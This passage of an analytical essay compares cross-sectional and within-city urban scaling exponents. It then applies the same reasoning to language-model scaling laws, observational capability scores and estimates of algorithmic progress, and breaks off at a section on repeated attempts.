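| Within, controlling for workers' individual careers as well | 0.094 | 6.7% |

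(Keuschnigg gives 9.4% and 3.9% per doubling for the exponents 0.094 and 0.039, which is the usual slip of reading the exponent as a percentage.)

Without controls, the exponent within labour markets is about 20 times the cross-sectional one. Swedish wages rose by two thirds over the period, and in a plot of one city's wages against its size, the whole rise appears to be an effect of size. The controls remove nearly nine tenths of the exponent, but the remainder is still 2.4 times the cross-sectional value. Keuschnigg takes this as a sign that cities change over time in a different way from how they vary at one date. He also found that wages grew superlinearly in every labour market, although the power law fitted poorly in those with fewer than about 75,000 inhabitants.

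The remaining gap is less certain than it looks, because he measured a city's size by the number of its men in the sample. That number rose 2.45-fold across the whole sample from 1990 to 2012, while the Swedish population grew by only about a tenth. This matters little when comparing cities in the same year, as long as the sample covers a similar share of each. But when one city is followed over time, a doubling of the men in the sample doesn't mean that the city doubled in size, so 0.094 and 0.039 don't quite measure the same thing.

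### How many histories add up to one exponent

*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026), a revised version of *On the Meaning of Urban Scaling*, derives the exact relation between the two exponents. It starts from the histories of individual cities and calculates what a comparison across those cities at one time would show.

Write x for the logarithm of a city's population and y for the logarithm of the quantity of interest, such as its built-up area. Over a few years, the path of city i is close to a straight line on the logarithmic plot:

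y_i = c_i + b_i × x_i

Here b_i is the city's own exponent and c_i is its level, which sets the height of its line. Each city can have a different value of both. Ordinary least squares across all the cities at that date gives the slope

b_cross = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

The variance Var(x) measures how widely the cities' sizes are spread. The covariance Cov(x, y) measures how far y tends to be high where x is high. Now replace y with c + b × x, and split each city's exponent into the average over all cities, m, and its deviation from that average, b − m. The covariance of x with m × x is just m × Var(x), so

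b_cross = m + Cov(x, c) / Var(x) + Cov(x, (b − m) × x) / Var(x)

People usually hope to learn the average m from a cross-section. The expression with c is a level effect, the slope we would get by plotting the cities' levels against their log populations. It is negative if large cities tend to have low levels. The last expression is an effect of unequal exponents. It is zero if all cities have the same exponent, and otherwise depends on how the exponents vary with size. The cross-sectional exponent equals the average m only if these two effects are both zero or cancel out.

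Marquis and Barthelemy find that in their data the two effects often have opposite signs and largely cancel. This is partly due to the choice of units. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has an exponent of 1.0, a city of 10 million has one of 1.2, and the slope between them is 1.1. If we count population in persons, the level effect is −0.6 and the effect of unequal exponents is +0.6. If we count in millions, both are zero. A city's level is the height of its line at a population of 1, and changing the unit moves that point, so each effect depends on the unit but their sum does not.

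The formula is also an identity, so it holds whatever causes cities to grow. Marquis and Barthelemy show that it reproduces the measured exponents for area, wages and traffic delay, which confirms that the local straight lines are good approximations. The formula doesn't explain why cities have different levels.

### Three cities that never change density

An example with three cities shows how large the level effect can be. In each city, the amount of land used per person never changes.

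| Population | Land per person | Built-up area |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400 m² | 40 km² |
| 1 million | 200 m² | 200 km² |
| 10 million | 100 m² | 1,000 km² |

Each city's own exponent is 1, because its area doubles when its population does. Across the three cities, a population 100 times larger goes with an area 25 times larger, so the cross-sectional exponent is log 25 / log 100, or 0.70. The three points lie exactly on the line, so a researcher could not tell from the fit that the exponents differ. In the formula, the average exponent is 1, the effect of unequal exponents is zero, and the level effect is log(100/400) / log 100, or −0.30.

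Someone who used the line to predict the smallest city's growth would expect it to cover 200 square kilometres when it reached a million people, but it would cover 400. Later snapshots wouldn't reveal the error. If all three cities doubled in population, they would cover 80, 400 and 2,000 square kilometres, and the exponent would again be 0.70. An exponent can be stable without describing any city's growth, so the fact that cross-sectional exponents for wages have hardly moved in decades doesn't establish a law of how cities grow.

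Marquis and Barthelemy also show how such differences in density could arise. In their model, each city grows at one density until its population reaches a threshold, after which each newcomer takes up a different amount of land. The threshold varies from city to city, and at any one date large cities are more likely to have passed theirs. The cross-sectional exponent is therefore below 1 if newcomers after the threshold use less land, and above 1 if they use more. Within each city, land area grows nearly in proportion to population both before and after the threshold.

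### What the data give for land and wages

Real cities resemble the example to some extent. For 19 cities with yearly data over about 30 years, Marquis and Barthelemy found cross-sectional exponents for built-up area of about 0.5 to 0.7. Each city's history, however, was close to a straight line on ordinary axes, or to two with a change of density between them. When they fitted power laws to the individual histories anyway, the exponents averaged 1.06 but ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. A dataset covering 1800 to 2000 also showed roughly proportional growth in individual cities, but its cross-sectional exponents were above 1. If the same kind of growth can appear sublinear in one set of cities and superlinear in another, the cross-sectional exponent doesn't measure how individual cities grow.

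The finding of constant density comes from only nineteen cities and is not settled. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) also reports that built-up area scales sublinearly with population across cities, but finds that it grows faster than population in most individual cities. Both results contradict the idea, suggested by the cross-section, that a city becomes denser as it grows, but they disagree on whether its density stays the same or falls.

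The gap is much wider for wages. Across 363 American metropolitan areas in 2006, the exponent was 1.13, and it was similar in other years between 1969 and 2015. The exponents for individual areas over time usually averaged between 4 and 5.

An exponent of 4 to 5 can't be the effect of population alone. It would mean that a 10% larger population raises a city's total wages by about 50%, which no theory of cities predicts. As in Sweden, something else was raising wages at the same time.

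### Growth that has nothing to do with size

Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), who defend cross-sectional scaling, explain such exponents in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*. They argue that cross-sectional and longitudinal exponents measure different mixtures of the effect of size and the passage of time.

The argument starts from the cross-sectional law, with a prefactor that can change from year to year:

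Y_i(t) = Y0(t) × N_i(t)^b

Y0 rises when all cities become more productive at a given size, for example because of new technology. Take logarithms and look at the change over a year. If b stays constant and the city keeps its position relative to the line, the growth rate of Y is the growth rate of the prefactor, g, plus b times the growth rate of the population, n. The city's own exponent is the growth rate of Y divided by n, so

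b_i = b + g/n

The exponent measured within a city is therefore the cross-sectional exponent plus a term that grows without limit as population growth approaches zero. The table shows the within-city exponent for b = 1.13 when wages at a given city size rise by 2% a year.

| Population growth per year | City's own exponent |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.63 |
| 2% | 2.13 |
| 1% | 3.13 |
| 0.1% | 21.13 |
| −1% | −0.87 |

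Size has the same effect on wages in all five cities. A stagnant city has a very large exponent because its wages rise while its population hardly changes, and a shrinking city has a negative exponent because its wages rise as people leave.

This happens with real data. *Urban Scaling of Cities in the Netherlands* (2015) followed Dutch cities for about 25 years and found an exponent of 3.92 for the economic output of Eindhoven, or 3.01 for its wider urban area. The paper calls such exponents meaningless for cities with little population growth. Depersin and Barthelemy found that their exponents for traffic delay tended to be lower in faster-growing cities, though they had few cities to test this on. Among their steady cities, booming Phoenix had the lowest exponent and Buffalo, which did not grow as fast, had one of the highest at 4.28, which fits the formula.

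The formula also accounts for the American wage figures. If population grows by 1% a year and wages at a given city size by 3%, the average city's own exponent is about 4.1. If the wages are in current dollars, inflation is part of that 3%. Marquis and Barthelemy remark that the average exponent within cities agreed well with the cross-sectional one only right after the 2008 crisis. They don't explain why, but the formula predicts that when wages at a given city size stop rising, g is close to zero and the two exponents should be nearly equal.

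Bettencourt and colleagues prefer the cross-sectional exponent because it avoids dividing by n and is closer to what the theory predicts. In a press release by Marshall (2020), *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change*, Bettencourt said time and population size "need to be treated separately because they express different phenomena". This is more cautious than the 2007 paper, which presented the scaling relations as predictions for single cities.

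### Two accounts of the same numbers

Marquis and Barthelemy accept the formula as mathematics but reject the conclusion. They argue that the infinite exponents come from forcing a single power law with a fixed prefactor onto each city's history. Where land use is proportional to population, a city's exponent is 1 however slowly it grows. They consider the individual histories fundamental and the cross-section a by-product, whereas Bettencourt and colleagues derive the histories from the cross-section.

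The three cities show why the dispute is hard to settle. When all of them double in population, the cross-sectional exponent stays at 0.70 and the prefactor rises by 23%. The growth formula then correctly gives each city an exponent of 0.70 + 0.30 = 1. One description is that each city's area grows in proportion to its population, and the cities differ in density. Another is that size has an effect of 0.70, and a general trend towards more land per person happens to make up the difference. Both descriptions fit perfectly as long as all cities grow at the same rate.

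Researchers can separate the effect of population from a general trend over time by comparing cities that grow at different rates. Suppose another city of a million people doesn't grow at all while the others double. It will still cover 200 square kilometres if area depends only on population, but about 246 if there is also a general trend towards more land per person. Researchers can therefore plot each city's growth in Y against its growth in population over the same years. The slope estimates the effect of population, and the height of the line at zero population growth estimates the general trend. This method avoids dividing by each city's population growth, which can produce enormous exponents for cities that barely grow.

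The answer may well depend on the quantity. A city whose population stops growing is unlikely to double its built-up area, but its wages will keep rising with the rest of the country's. The growth formula therefore seems to describe wages better, while proportional growth may describe land better.

### Removing the common trend

Two other teams tried to subtract the general trend before comparing the exponents. In *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020) examined economic output and the length of the water supply network in 5,507 Brazilian cities from 1998 to 2014, and independently derived the same growth formula. (This is the Ribeiro who wrote the review with Netto, not the one who studied carbon dioxide.)

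For output, the cross-sectional exponent averaged 1.04 and hardly changed. The exponents within cities were much higher until Ribeiro and colleagues divided each city's output by the common prefactor for that year. After that, they were scattered around the cross-sectional value.

The same correction moved the exponents for water networks further apart. The cross-sectional exponent was below 1 and falling, because networks expanded faster in small cities than in large ones. No single trend applied to all cities, so subtracting one couldn't make the exponents agree. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that large cities had built their networks earlier and that small ones were catching up. If so, the cross-sectional exponent for water partly reflects how far the technology had spread when the data were collected.

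For both quantities, the uncorrected exponents came closer to the cross-sectional ones when the average included only cities that had grown a lot. The formula predicts this, since g/n shrinks as n rises. However, only 13 cities had grown at least fourfold, so the average for the fastest-growing cities is not very reliable.

The formula's good fit in Brazil is weaker evidence than it seems. Ribeiro and colleagues plot a curve for output that assumes a cross-sectional exponent of 1.15, and they report that it matches the data very well, even though their own fits average 1.04. In slow-growing cities the general trend dominates the formula, so almost any reasonable cross-sectional exponent would fit.

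Hong and colleagues, in *The universal pathway to innovative urban economies* (2020), studied how employment in American cities shifts from manual work to services. They argue that a single city passes through the same stages over time that we see when comparing small cities with large ones, with the change coming at about 1.2 million inhabitants. They removed national growth from each city's history and scored how closely the resulting exponent matched the cross-sectional one:

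S = 1 − |city's exponent − cross-sectional exponent| / cross-sectional exponent

A perfect match scores 1, and the average was about 0.7. The score is too lenient to support Hong and colleagues' view that this is strong agreement. If the cross-sectional exponent is 1.2, a city where jobs grow in proportion to population has an exponent of 1 and scores 0.83. That is above the reported average, even though the city's size has no effect on jobs per person.

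Marquis and Barthelemy object that the exponents in both studies agree only after division by a quantity that describes the whole country. The three cities support this objection. If we divide their areas by the common prefactor as their populations double, each city's exponent becomes 0.70, exactly matching the cross-section, even though no city's density has changed. When all cities grow at the same rate, this division always makes the exponents agree.

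Brazilian cities grew at very different rates, but the result for output is still weak evidence, because the common prefactor comes from a fit to the same cities. Suppose output grew by 5% a year in every city. If population grew by 1% a year on average and the cross-sectional exponent stayed at 1.04, the prefactor would grow by 3.96% a year. Dividing output by the prefactor would leave growth of 1.04% a year in every city. A city with average population growth would then have a corrected exponent of 1.04, the same as the cross-sectional value, even though population had no effect on its output. A city whose population grew by 2% a year would have a corrected exponent of 0.52. Corrected exponents centred on the cross-sectional value therefore don't show that output depends on population growth. A better test is whether the corrected exponents stay the same or fall in faster-growing cities.

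### What each exponent can support

A cross-sectional exponent describes how large and small cities differ at a given date. It gives the effect of adding people to a city only if population accounts for those differences, rather than something else such as a good harbour or an early start in finance. Removing the trend over time doesn't solve this problem, because such advantages may have helped the large cities grow.

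Forecasts often use comparisons across cities to predict what will happen as cities grow. Marquis and Barthelemy criticise a 2010 study in which Hankey and Marshall combined population growth scenarios with cross-sectional relations to predict greenhouse gas emissions from American cars. Such a forecast assumes that each growing city will develop the density and transport systems of today's larger cities, but an expanding city in the Sun Belt may never become as dense as New York.

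Critics have to be just as careful with longitudinal exponents. The average of 4 to 5 for American wages shows that cities don't move along the cross-sectional line, but it doesn't measure the effect of growth. The city in the table above with 1% population growth has an exponent of 3.13, which is valid only at that growth rate. If its population growth rises to 2% a year, extrapolating from its own history predicts that total wages will grow by 6.3% a year. The formula predicts only 4.3%, because faster population growth doesn't speed up the general trend.

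A forecast of wages in one city therefore needs separate estimates of the effect of size and the general trend, and the trend usually matters more. If a city grows by 1% a year for 20 years, an exponent of 1.13 implies that its larger size will raise wages per person by 2.6%. A trend of 2% a year raises them by 49% over the same period, so knowing the exponent exactly would still leave most of the forecast increase unexplained.

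## Does a comparison across AI models show what more compute will do?

Unlike urban researchers, AI developers can separate the effect of size from everything else that changes over time. They can train models of several sizes with the same recipe (the architecture, data, optimiser and settings), so that the models differ in little besides size and the amount of training.

### One recipe or many developers

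Researchers call a set of small runs made for this purpose a scaling ladder. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes one with models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, each trained on one to ten times the compute-optimal amount of text. The method uses a model's parameter count and number of training tokens to predict its loss on a particular test, then uses that loss to predict its accuracy. Training the whole ladder took 1% of the compute used for the two large models it was meant to predict. On four of the eight tests, the predictions were off by 6.9 points on average, often because scores on those tests fluctuate a lot during training.

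*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* uses a larger set of 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of text. In a design like this, the training recipe changes only where the researchers change it. Porian and colleagues found that giving every model a warm-up of the same length handicaps the small ones, so researchers have to keep the rule for choosing settings fixed, though the settings themselves may differ between models.

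Outsiders often can't afford to train a series of models that differ only in scale, so they compare models that different developers have released. This is like comparing different cities. The larger models may be better because they are larger, or because developers who can pay for large runs also have better data and engineers. Comparing one developer's successive releases is more like following a single city over time, since the training recipe usually improves as the models grow.

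### A common scale for different families

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way to use released models despite their different recipes. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, which test knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. A family is a group of models that one developer trained at several sizes with much the same recipe, such as Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

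The eight scores largely repeat one another. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three account for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as eight. These numbers are its position S in a "capability space". Two equations connect it to compute and to other tests:

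S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

logit(accuracy) = β · S + α

C is training compute, and the logit maps accuracies between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to family f, while β and α are the same for every family. The method therefore assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Two models with the same S should do equally well on a new test, however they were trained.

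"Efficiency" describes these differences only loosely, because the families' lines have different slopes. If one recipe simply got three times as much out of each operation as another, the lines would be parallel. In the fits that Ruan and colleagues plot, a tenfold increase in compute raises the first component by 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family, and by 0.52 for Llama-2. At those rates, OPT's recipe would need 10,000 times the compute to gain what Llama-2's gains from ten times. Part of the difference may come from the range of model sizes, since the smallest OPT models probably score close to chance on several benchmarks, and extra compute hardly raises scores at that level.

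To put all models on one axis, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capability into the compute that Llama-2's recipe would have needed to reach it. For small models, this conversion can't be taken literally. Judged by the first component alone, an OPT model trained with 10^21 operations counts as nearly 10^22 Llama-2 operations, which makes OPT's older recipe look about ten times as efficient as Llama-2's. The Llama-2 line is fitted to only three models, and it has to be extrapolated to reach that OPT model, because even the smallest of the three used 84 times as much compute. The conversion only relabels the axis, so it doesn't affect the method's predictions.

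### What the held-out tests measured

Ruan and colleagues normally fitted their law to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2, then used it to predict 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic they used a lower cut-off, because too many of the 47 already did well. The table converts their squared errors on the stronger models into typical errors, in percentage points of accuracy.

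| Test | Predicted from compute | Predicted from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions remained accurate.

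These are good results, but the method predicts a model's performance on one test from its scores on others, whereas a developer wants to predict it from compute. Those scores exist only once somebody has trained and tested the model. Likewise, an urban researcher might predict a city's patents quite well from its wages and research jobs without learning anything about the effect of population. To predict the effect of ten times the compute, Ruan and colleagues need the slope θ_f, which they estimate by comparing models within one family. Pooling 21 families improves the estimate of how scores on different tests are related, but not the estimate of θ_f. Ruan and colleagues write that the method doesn't carry over directly to pretraining, and that it ignores leaked test questions and differences within families.

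Later tests mostly support the method for its intended use. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the older models in a set of 38 to predict the scores of the newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 points when predicting from the first component and 10.2 when predicting from compute. They also forecast only the best models of each period, using either release date or compute to predict the first component and then the score. Release date gave the smaller error (8.2 points against 10.5), though few models were left to test this on. Release date reflects both larger budgets and better recipes, so it can predict well without separating their effects. They add that a compute law fitted to one family would underestimate future scores, because later families have better recipes.

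Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, held out each of 19 reasoning tasks in turn. On all 19, capability scores predicted the strongest results better than parameter count did, with an average squared error of 1.47 against 3.56 on the logit scale. An alternative statistical model that separates size from capability had an error of 1.16, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

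Kearns's claim that the dominant component is a proxy for model size seems too strong. In Kearns's own factor analysis, size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. A mere proxy should also predict about as badly as size itself, although the smaller components may account for some of the improvement over size. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026), replacing parameter count with a capability score also let one law describe two families of models learning to handle images, and the average error in their training loss fell from 0.038 to 0.009.

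### Four thousand models, far fewer observations

Larger collections of models don't necessarily contain much more information. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,287 models that people had submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, by March 2025. Many are variants that contributors made from a few base models by training them further, merging the parameters of several models, or storing the parameters at lower precision. Statisticians call it pseudo-replication when a study counts such related cases as independent.

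Suppose 4,000 entries consist of 40 base models with 100 variants each, and that variants of one base share 80% of the variation that size doesn't explain. Because they also share the base model's size, the extra variants add almost no information about the slope, just as entering London a hundred times with slightly different wages would add little to a study of cities. The usual formula for clustered data gives 4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.8), or about 50 independent observations. A confidence interval that ignored the clustering would be about nine times too narrow.

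Hardy and colleagues account for some of this dependence by recording who contributed each model, its architecture and how it was tuned for use. They then measure how far the effect of size varies between these groups and between the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Their reliability figure for the slope is

R = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

For raw benchmark scores, the square of the average slope is 1.12 times the variance of the slopes, so R is 1.12/2.12, or 0.53. The standard deviation of the slopes is then about 94% of their average. If the slopes are normally distributed, larger models do worse than smaller ones in about one context in seven.

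According to the published breakdown, 53% of that variation involves differences between benchmarks. This part is harmless, because there is no reason to expect scores on easy and hard tests to change equally with model size. Without the benchmark terms, the reliability would be about 0.70. The remaining variation comes from architecture, contributors and tuning, and is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single scaling law for all developers.

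The second figure, 0.97, describes a different quantity. Hardy and colleagues used the models' answers to individual questions to estimate a general factor, the ability that all six benchmarks measure, and a separate factor for whatever else each benchmark measures. With controls for contributor and tuning, the general factor rises by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters.

The formula for R is the same, but its variance term now reflects how much this slope changes when it is estimated from different samples of questions. The slope's standard deviation across those samples is only 18% of the slope. Hardy and colleagues say in a footnote that the two figures are not directly exchangeable, so the rise from 0.53 to 0.97 doesn't measure how much noise they removed. Differences between benchmarks lowered the first figure but can't lower the second, because there is only one general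 factor.

The contrast supports the modest claim that larger models on this leaderboard tend to be more capable in general, whichever questions the researchers sample, but it doesn't support forecasts of particular skills. Apart from the general factor, only the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro keeps a sizeable slope of 0.52, with a reliability of 0.57. The other five slopes lie between −0.08 and 0.13.

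The contrast also doesn't show what extra compute would do, because size here means parameters, and larger models may also have had more or better training text. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as causal or the leaderboard as representative, and note that factor models of this type are known to exaggerate the general factor in data on people. Their ranking is also least stable among the top models, which are the ones most forecasts are about. When they ranked models by the general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

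### Better recipes and bigger budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens when the quality of a recipe is related to the size of the run. Suppose a developer's recipe makes each training token worth e^q ordinary tokens, where q is unknown to the researcher, and loss falls with the effective amount of data to the power −b. A regression across developers then estimates

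b_fitted = b × (1 + Cov(log D, q) / Var(log D))

where D is the number of tokens after removing the common trend over time. This is the neural version of the level effect that Marquis and Barthelemy found for cities, although Whitfill doesn't mention cities. The fitted exponent is too high if the developers with the most data also have the best recipes. It is too low if good recipes let developers manage with less data.

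Theory doesn't settle which of these is true. Controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues (2024) found only about 0.04 in a regression across historical language models. Underestimating the effect of data inflates the improvement attributed to the passage of time. As a result, Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the regression overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. The size of the bias is very uncertain. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and recipe quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

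A ninefold reduction in the growth rate is probably too much for algorithmic progress as a whole. Ho and colleagues put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, and dividing that growth rate by nine would leave a gain of about threefold over the whole period. But Gundlach and colleagues measured an eightfold difference between an older type of network and a modern one in tiny models. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

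### How 0.05 can look like 0.09

Even if recipe quality is unrelated to size at any given date, better recipes distort the trend over time. The rates in the following example are illustrative. Suppose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 under any fixed recipe. Compute grows fourfold a year, and each year's better recipes are worth another threefold. Loss then falls as if compute had grown twelvefold, but a plot against actual compute shows only the fourfold growth. The apparent exponent is

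0.05 × log 12 / log 4 = 0.09

This is the growth-rate formula for cities, with better recipes in place of the general rise in wages, so the result depends on how fast compute grows.

| Growth of compute per year | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.074 |
| 4-fold | 0.090 |
| 2-fold | 0.129 |
| 10% | 0.63 |

The effect of compute is the same in every row. With today's recipe, halving the reducible loss would take a million times the compute, but someone who mistook 0.09 for the effect of compute would expect it to take 2,300 times. The historical trend still gives the right date if compute keeps growing and recipes keep improving at the same rates, which together would halve the loss in 5.6 years. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, halving the loss would take 7.7 years, and compute would have grown only about 200-fold by then.

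Published estimates are close to these rates. Gundlach and colleagues cite yearly growth by a factor of 4.1 in the compute of notable models and 2.83 in efficiency. However, according to a forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, similar-looking estimates of efficiency gains, of three to four times a year, measure different things, since some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

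### Gains that grow with the budget

The example also assumes that a better recipe helps by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with LSTMs, an earlier type of network that processes text one token at a time. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs.

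The exponents differ, so the Transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. If an LSTM uses compute C, a Transformer can match its loss with C/f, where f grows as C to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093). This factor almost doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, it was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

Most other innovations they tested changed the prefactor but hardly the exponent. A Transformer with four newer components replaced by older ones had an exponent of −0.089, and the choice of optimiser made little difference either. Their estimate for 2023 compute budgets combines three factors:

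| Change | Gain in efficiency | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule for model size | 352-fold | Yes |
| 2020 rule to 2022 rule | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | Mostly |

The two changes that depend on compute make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But at 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

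The total is much less certain than whether the exponents differ. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, which implies a run of about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about 65,000-fold beyond that run. If the loss at 10^16 operations is held fixed, making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

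Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might explain most of the measured progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests this by combining model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with text collections from 2019 to 2025. It says a naive interpretation of the result would credit data with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that past progress mostly favoured large scales.

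If they are right, though, the growth-rate formula needs another term, because it assumes that the exponent b stays constant while the prefactor rises for all models. A recipe that changes b helps large models more than small ones, so there is no common trend to subtract. Ribeiro and colleagues had the same problem with Brazilian water networks.

### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which counts as zero progress. The developer has invented nothing new, and all of the 63% comes from moving to scales where LSTMs fall further behind.

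A similar problem had already appeared in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, found that progress at a given compute budget ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. It had too few suitable models to test whether scale explains the differences.

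The choice of reference matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two models. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute, so better algorithms keep raising capability even if T is fixed. In the extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and capability then stays at T² unless compute grows.

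Neither extreme fits the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues. Some of the gains they counted, about 2.6-fold, don't depend on scale, and the Transformer's advantage was useful even in very small models. The gain over LSTMs is irrelevant to a developer who wants to know what ten times the compute would do for a current model. That developer needs the exponent from a ladder of models trained with the current recipe.

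## Can a smooth average hide parts that behave differently?

A scaling ladder can predict how a model's loss will fall with more compute, but that loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. An urban wage exponent also describes an average, taken over everyone who works in a city. An average can follow a power law closely even if most of the people or tasks it covers don't.

### Whose output rises with city size

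In *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities*, Arvidsson, Lovsjö and Keuschnigg (2023) used data on individual people and firms to examine urban averages. They fitted exponents to six averages, such as the wage per worker. Because these are averages, not city totals, an exponent above 0 means superlinear scaling. They then removed the top 10% of people or firms in every city and refitted the exponents.

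If everyone in a large city earned the same percentage more than their counterpart in a small one, this would not change the exponents, because it would lower every city's average by the same percentage. But all six exponents fell.

| Measure | Places compared | Fall in exponent without the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Online friendships per user | 177 Russian cities | 43% |
| Links between firms through staff who change jobs | 70 Swedish labour markets | 44% |
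| Firms' revenue per employee | 70 Swedish labour markets | 60% |
| Wages of full-time workers | 70 Swedish labour markets | 31% |
| Patents per inventor | US metropolitan areas | 38% |
| Research grants per recipient | US metropolitan areas | 32% |

They also replaced each city's mean with its median, which describes the person or firm in the middle. The exponents for medians were 36% to 80% lower than those for means, and 58% lower on average. The logarithm of the mean is the logarithm of the median plus the logarithm of their ratio, and least-squares slopes add up in the same way, so the exponent for the mean is exactly the exponent for the median plus the exponent for the ratio. On average, then, 58% of the measured effect of size comes from the wider gap between mean and median in larger cities.

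Suppose the exponent for mean output is 0.15 and the exponent for median output is 58% lower, at 0.063. When population doubles, the mean rises by 11% but the median by only 4.5%. In a city a hundred times larger, the mean is twice as high and the median about a third higher.

The gap also explains much of why some industries scale more steeply than others. For revenue per employee, the exponent was 0.159 in finance, law and consulting, but 0.010 in hospitality. Using medians shrank the difference from 0.150 to 0.026. A few very successful firms in the largest cities account for most of the original difference.

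The extra output behind the superlinear exponents is still real, and the top firms are part of how large cities produce it. Small-sample bias doesn't explain the result. When Arvidsson and colleagues reassigned people and firms to cities at random 1,000 times, the exponents were no longer distinguishable from zero.

The findings undermine inferences from a city's average to its individual residents. Arvidsson and colleagues object that the usual theories treat residents as roughly alike. They acknowledge that a newer version of Bettencourt's theory allows for inequality, but say it treats inequality and scaling as having separate causes.

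Their own explanation is that large cities help people who are already doing well. They followed 1.4 million Swedish earners from age 30 to 40. The exponent hardly changed among people with middling wages at 30, but it grew to 0.089 among those in the top tenth. It would have reached only 0.060 if the top tenth's wages had grown as fast as those of middling earners with similar degrees.

Migration adds to the effect. By age 40, 18.9% of the top earners in small cities had left, compared with 8.7% in large ones. Allowing for these moves raises the exponent from 0.089 to 0.119, so some of the difference between cities comes from who moves there. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) had already attributed about half of the superlinear scaling of Swedish wages to migration and the make-up of the population.

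Other countries show a similar pattern. Sarkar, Phibbs and colleagues (2015), in *The scaling of income inequality in cities*, found that total income in Australian cities grew slightly faster than population, with exponents of 1.03 to 1.05 depending on how they drew the city boundaries. The total hid a difference between income groups, whose exponents ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 for the lowest incomes and from 1.00 to 1.21 for the highest. In France, *Income Inequalities Increase with City Size* (2023) finds that both the mean and the spread of incomes rise with the logarithm of population, and that these two increases fully account for the different trends among rich and poor.

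The trend towards inequality is itself an average. *A universal scaling law of intra-urban inequality* covers more than 11,000 cities and finds that larger ones have more unequal access to green space and more uneven surface temperatures. But population explains only 4% of the variation in either kind of inequality, so the law is nearly useless for predicting a particular city.

### A power law that no task follows

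In AI, the clearest case of an average that differs from its parts comes from letting a model try each task many times. Suppose it solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the task is still unsolved after k attempts is

(1 − p)^k

This fall is exponential, since each further attempt removes the same fraction of what is left. It is much faster than a power law, where getting the same reduction again requires multiplying the number of attempts.

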